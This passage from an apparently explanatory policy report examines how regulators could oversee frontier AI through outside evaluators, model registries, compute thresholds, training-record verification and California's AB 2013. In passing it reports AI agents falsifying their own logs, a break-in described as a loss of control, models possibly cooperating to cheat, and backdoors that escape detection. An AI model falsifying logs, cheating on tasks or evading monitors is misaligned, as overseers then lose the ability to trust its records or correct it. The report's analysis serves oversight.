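The dismissals may make evaluation harder either way. Employees who do not know what they may tell an evaluator have a strong reason to say as little as possible. OpenAI's lists of approved contacts might help, because people on them would at least know they have permission to talk. But that permission is of limited value if they can still lose their jobs over a mistake that no rule defines. Written rules about what staff can share, and an independent appeal when the company alleges a breach, would protect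 both employees and trade secrets.

### What do regulators and universities gain?

Regulators learn things from outside evaluations that they might not otherwise know. METR's November report disclosed that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Earlier in the year, the public had learned of Claude Mythos only through a leak. The report gives little technical detail, but a government that reads it knows what to ask about next.

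Officials can also compare an outside report with a developer's own account. An evaluator's findings might, for example, reveal a false statement that California could penalise under SB 53. In November the state sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The outside investigators examined only some aspects of that incident and none of the others. The lawsuit may let California demand documents about the rest.

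The European Commission might be able to obtain private evaluations, such as the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring, through its power to request information. It would have to show that it needed the report to judge compliance and that the AI Act covered the models involved. A regulator without such a power sees only the redacted version available to the public.

Universities mainly gain new questions to study. They could give groups of open-weight models impossible tasks and see whether the models cooperate to cheat. They could also test how often an AI analyst misses deception in another model's transcript, using transcripts where the researchers already know whether the model was deceptive. This second test would help evaluators judge how far they can trust the tools they used at OpenAI. But university researchers would still need OpenAI's transcripts and model to confirm what happened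 in July.

Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and many independent auditors with less. The two could work together if the embedded evaluators published enough of their methods for others to repeat them on open models. They could do this without publishing the test questions. Outsiders could then find flaws in a method even if they could not check a particular result.

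Private evaluators do not automatically share information with the regulators and academics Hadfield wants it to reach. The proposed FRONTIER Act would make licensed assessors report directly to the government. Until Congress passes such a law, companies could voluntarily give a regulator the unredacted version of each evaluation, in confidence. The American testing centre would be an obvious recipient, despite its small budget. University researchers would still have to work from the published version.

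## What would records of training runs tell a regulator?

A regulator could learn from the records of a training run how much computation the developer used, what data it chose, what behaviour it rewarded and how the model changed during training. The records are much less useful for predicting what the finished model will do. They would still supply missing information, because outside evaluators work inside only a few companies, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lasts just four months. A regulator would also need to know that the records were true and complete. Researchers have designed ways to check this, but the published tests used models far smaller than frontier models.

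### What a run leaves behind

| Record | What a regulator could find out | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation | Whether the run crossed a legal threshold, and its size compared with other runs | What the model can do |
| Datasets and their sources | Whether the developer used personal data, copyrighted works, hacking code or published test questions | What the model learned from them |
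| Checkpoints | When an ability or a bad habit appeared | Why it appeared, without further experiments |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | What the developer rewarded, and whether a model could earn the reward by cheating | Whether the model behaves the same way in ordinary use |
| Logs and transcripts | What went wrong, what staff changed and when | Anything nobody logged |
| Test results during training | How early the developer knew about a dangerous ability | Abilities the developer never tested |

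The experiment that fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code shows the limits of a single record. A regulator who read all 6,000 training examples would have seen flawed programs, but nothing about the tyrants and hitmen that came up in the model's answers after training. With checkpoints from before and after the fine-tuning, the regulator could have asked both versions the same questions and noticed the change, but only if they thought to ask about something other than code.

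Regulators can write more precise rules by combining records. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) gives an example that combines three: if a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code, and the training uses more than a set amount of computation, the model must score below a set limit on chosen tests. He adds that nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run, so regulators would have trouble choosing these limits.

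A regulator would need to be especially careful with logs that the model can write to. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their logs in July 2026, so a regulator would want some records that the model cannot reach, such as those kept by the computers that run the training.

### A registry that buyers help to enforce

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed that developers confidentially report the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their largest models to a secure government office. Developers would not have to hand over the weights or data files, or meet any safety standard. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive answers would at least lose its registration.

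McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out the details, with Hadfield as a co-author. A developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public if the model met any of these conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Its training used at least 10¹⁴ tokens of data.
- It uses at least 10¹² weights at a time while running.
- Its training used at least 10²³ FLOP, and it either learned mainly from data in a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or hacking, or has shown that it makes dangerous work in that field easier.

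An entry would include the amount of computation, the amount and types of data, a general description of the model's design, its security, and the results of any tests the developer has run. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Only approved officials could read the entries, but anyone could look up whether a model was registered.

McKernon and colleagues left out the sources and copyright status of the training data because they expected that requiring this information would lead developers to resist and delay the whole registry. Hadfield includes sources in her 2026 version. Sources matter to a regulator investigating a particular problem, because an entry that lists 40 trillion tokens of text does not show whether the text included a certain benchmark or people's private messages.

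The proposal's most unusual feature is the duty it places on buyers. In 2023, Hadfield and her co-authors wanted to make it unlawful for companies, individuals or governments to use an unregistered model. Her 2026 paper discusses penalties for commercial purchasers, who would have to check a model's registration much as employers check that new hires may legally work. Developers that did not register, including foreign ones, would lose business customers, and the government would need fewer inspectors.

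Officials could also stop a model quickly by suspending its registration. Hadfield suggests that a buyer's software might check the registration each time it sends the model a request. But a suspension, like Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026, would also cut off people using the model to fix weaknesses in software.

The 2024 design would not require a developer to register a model that only its staff use, and such a model has no buyers to check its registration. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can cause harm before release, and think governments should eventually get information during development. They start with public release because it is simpler and because developers train many models that they never release. But the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so this registry would not have listed it.

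### The American reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's 2023 reporting rule for models above 10²⁶ FLOP, part of Executive Order 14110, reached further into development. If such a model could also serve dangerous purposes, McKernon and colleagues explain, the developer had to report:

- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from attack
- who owned the weights and how they were secured
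- the results of relevant red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

The rule covered planned training, so officials could have learned about a model before it existed. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months. No known model had crossed the threshold by then. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some months later, xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took five times the threshold amount of computation to train.

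### Which computation counts?

For language models, a common estimate of training computation is:

C = 6ND

N is the number of active weights, meaning those the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Suppose a model has 400 billion active weights (4 × 10¹¹) and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10¹³):

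C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is just under 10²⁶. If reinforcement learning adds 20%, the total is 1.15 × 10²⁶, and the developer has to report. The model is also below the registry design's other two general thresholds, so whether the developer must register it depends on whether the rule counts reinforcement learning compute.

Even a rule that mentions reinforcement learning can leave it unclear which operations count. During this stage, the model generates answers, using about two operations per active weight for each token, and the developer then trains it on some of them, using about six. If the model generates sixteen answers of equal length for every one the developer uses, training accounts for only 6 of every 38 operations. A developer that counted only the training operations would stay below the threshold.

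| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pre-training and the training part of reinforcement learning | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pre-training and all of reinforcement learning | 1.15 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

An official could also get N wrong by counting all of a model's weights, because many large models use only a fraction of them for any one token. If this model had two trillion weights in total, using that number in the formula would give 4.8 × 10²⁶, five times the correct figure for pre-training.

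McKernon and colleagues would count all retraining, fine-tuning and other post-training. California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run. Some borderline cases remain under both approaches, partly because the measurements are imprecise. McKernon and colleagues would accept a figure within 10% of an independent estimate, so a developer could report 9.6 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was almost 1.07 × 10²⁶.

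### Why size is becoming a weaker sign of capability

Better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance. If that amount halves every eight months, the faster of two rates that McKernon and colleagues cite, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model two years later with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fixed threshold would miss the newer model even though it was just as capable. Kimi K2.5 roughly matches Grok 4 after a far smaller training run, which suggests that this is already happening.

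Developers can also improve a model's abilities after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model can perform better if it reasons for longer, makes many attempts at a problem or uses software that gives it tools and a memory. In one illustration, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches one trained with 10²⁶ by doing more computation on each request. The thresholds the paper reviews, including the EU's, do not count this later computation.

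According to Ansari, the AI researcher Sara Hooker goes further and argues that the relationship between training computation and risk is not stable at all. Other researchers he cites still see computation thresholds as useful for choosing which models to examine more closely. Before training starts, a regulator has few alternatives because the developer can estimate computation but there is no model to test. However, a low computation figure is poor evidence that a model is harmless.

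### Checking a report without trusting the reporter

A regulator could check a training record by repeating the whole run, but doing this routinely would cost as much as all the developers combined spend on computation. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a much cheaper method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every item of data. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the item.
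2. A public formula turns the hashes, together with a random number the developer chooses, into the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. The developer therefore can't easily invent a different dataset later that would lead to the same finished model.
3. The developer saves checkpoints during the run and gives the inspector the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The inspector tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of the data that the developer claims to have used just before it.
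5. The inspector re-runs a few segments between checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones.

The fourth step relies on a habit of language models, which briefly remember what they have just seen. The inspector measures this with the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts a text well:

memorisation = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on the training passage

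The memorisation score for a passage is the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on that passage, so losses of 3.0 and 2.8 give a score of 0.2. If the training record is accurate, the score typically jumps at the first checkpoint after the model was trained on the passage, then fades. Choi and colleagues estimate that these tests would cost 1.3% as much as the original run if the inspector samples 1% of the data. For Grok 4, that would be about $6.4 million, excluding the cost of re-running any segments.

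Re-run weights never match the recorded weights exactly, so the inspector divides the distance between the two by the average distance the weights moved during the segment, and accepts the record if the ratio is small enough.

#### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and then tried to fake its training records. When they joined the first half of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped suspiciously at the join. They then invented intermediate checkpoints to smooth out a jump, but these showed no sign of having memorised the training data. When they claimed to have used data they had skipped, a test for memorisation detected even small omissions.

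Secretly added data is harder to find, because the inspector cannot test for passages nobody has disclosed. Re-running a segment with added data exposed the addition, even when the extra data amounted to only 5% and came from a different source, but the inspector has to choose the right segment. If a developer adds data in half the segments, five random checks have a 97% chance of hitting at least one. If it adds data in only 10 of 1,000 segments, the inspector has to re-run about 260, roughly a quarter of the run, for a 95% chance. Large changes in the weights may show where to look, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected.

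#### What they would miss

The method also misses small changes to the weights, which someone could use to insert a backdoor, and it cannot yet detect a few copyrighted books in a huge dataset. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of that data during training and nobody can fix the order in advance. In the example above, reinforcement learning is the part of the run that takes the total over the threshold.

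The developer has to set up the procedure before training, so an inspector could not fully apply it to a finished run. The inspector would also need chips that can reproduce parts of the run, along with the developer's data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on an isolated computer that both sides trust. This would protect the developer's secrets, but the computer would need to be powerful enough for frontier models.

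None of these checks would reveal a second run that the developer never mentioned. To catch such runs, Shavit's design has AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they hold in memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match each copy to the record of a declared run. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could hide a large stock of them. Shavit points out that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold may lack the necessary security features, and inspectors may not be able to find them all.

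Neither paper reports a trial on a commercial frontier model. Shavit's paper proposes a design with unsolved technical problems. Choi and colleagues tested a GPT-2 run that took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 76 million times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The largest of the other models they tested had one billion weights. The memory effect grew stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but it appeared weaker near the end of training.

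### California's training-data law

California has taken a simpler approach by making developers publish a summary of their data. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems available to the public in the state. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the law's twelve required topics. They include:

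- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the approximate amount of data and when the developer collected it
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- how the developer cleaned or modified it
- whether the developer used artificially generated data.

The training data summary that California's AB 2013 requires can be general. An illustrator might learn that a company used a certain source during certain years, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, AB 2013 also has no enforcement provision of its own, so the attorney general would have to use California's general law against unfair competition.

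xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law. It argued, among other things, that the law violated its right to free speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In early March 2026, the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that it probably regulated commercial speech, since it gave customers facts they could use to choose between AI products. xAI also claimed that California was trying to influence its models' opinions, but Bernal found nothing in the law's wording to support this.

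Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, because the company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. According to Mondaq, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries. This suggests that developers can comply without revealing much, though it may also mean that the summaries contain little of value. The ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still win with better evidence. Its argument about compensation may be stronger for older systems, since the law also covers some released before it passed.

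xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, California urged the court to uphold Bernal's decision and argued that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported. The court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

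Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summaries to ingredient labels on food. They point out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used set of training images because the dataset was open to inspection. The example supports opening datasets more than publishing summaries, since a developer that hadn't noticed the images would not have mentioned them. A summary that named a public dataset could still help, because researchers could then examine the dataset themselves.

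### Trade secrets, paperwork and missing entries

Developers' strongest objection is that their records contain valuable secrets. Hadfield replies that governments already see confidential business details for purposes such as taxation, and that a registry would not publish what it received. This argument is stronger for the registry than for AB 2013, which makes the summaries available to competitors. Hackers would still have reason to attack a confidential registry. McKernon and colleagues would reduce the risk by asking for descriptions too general to let anyone copy the model. But such descriptions are hard to verify, and checking them by Choi and colleagues' method would require the data, code and weights that the registry is designed not to collect.

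Another objection is that officials will collect forms without learning much from them. Hadfield expects a registry's staff to build expertise by comparing developers across the industry. If one developer reported a dangerous ability, for example, the staff could ask whether others had tested for it. She also argues that companies should keep this information for their own good. The registry's usefulness depends on people who can interpret the entries, and the American testing centre, with its small budget, would struggle to take on that work alongside its other duties.

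Developers could also report selectively. McKernon and colleagues would require developers to share the results of tests they have run, but not to run particular tests, so a company could avoid reporting a dangerous ability by not looking for it. The proposal would also let a developer register similar models as a family and file full details mainly for the most capable version. A later version would usually need a full entry only if it was at least 20% larger, used at least 20% more data or computation, or showed a similar increase in a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer could just add the new version's name. Fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code would add almost nothing to its computation, so a change like the one in GPT-4o might never appear in the registry.

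Penalties for leaving things out would help only if someone discovered the omission. Regulators could make omissions easier to spot by requiring developers to declare tests and training runs before starting them, as American drug companies must submit their plans before human trials begin. An official could then ask about any declared test or run whose results were missing. Regulators would still depend on developers to declare each run, unless inspectors could detect runs from the chips.
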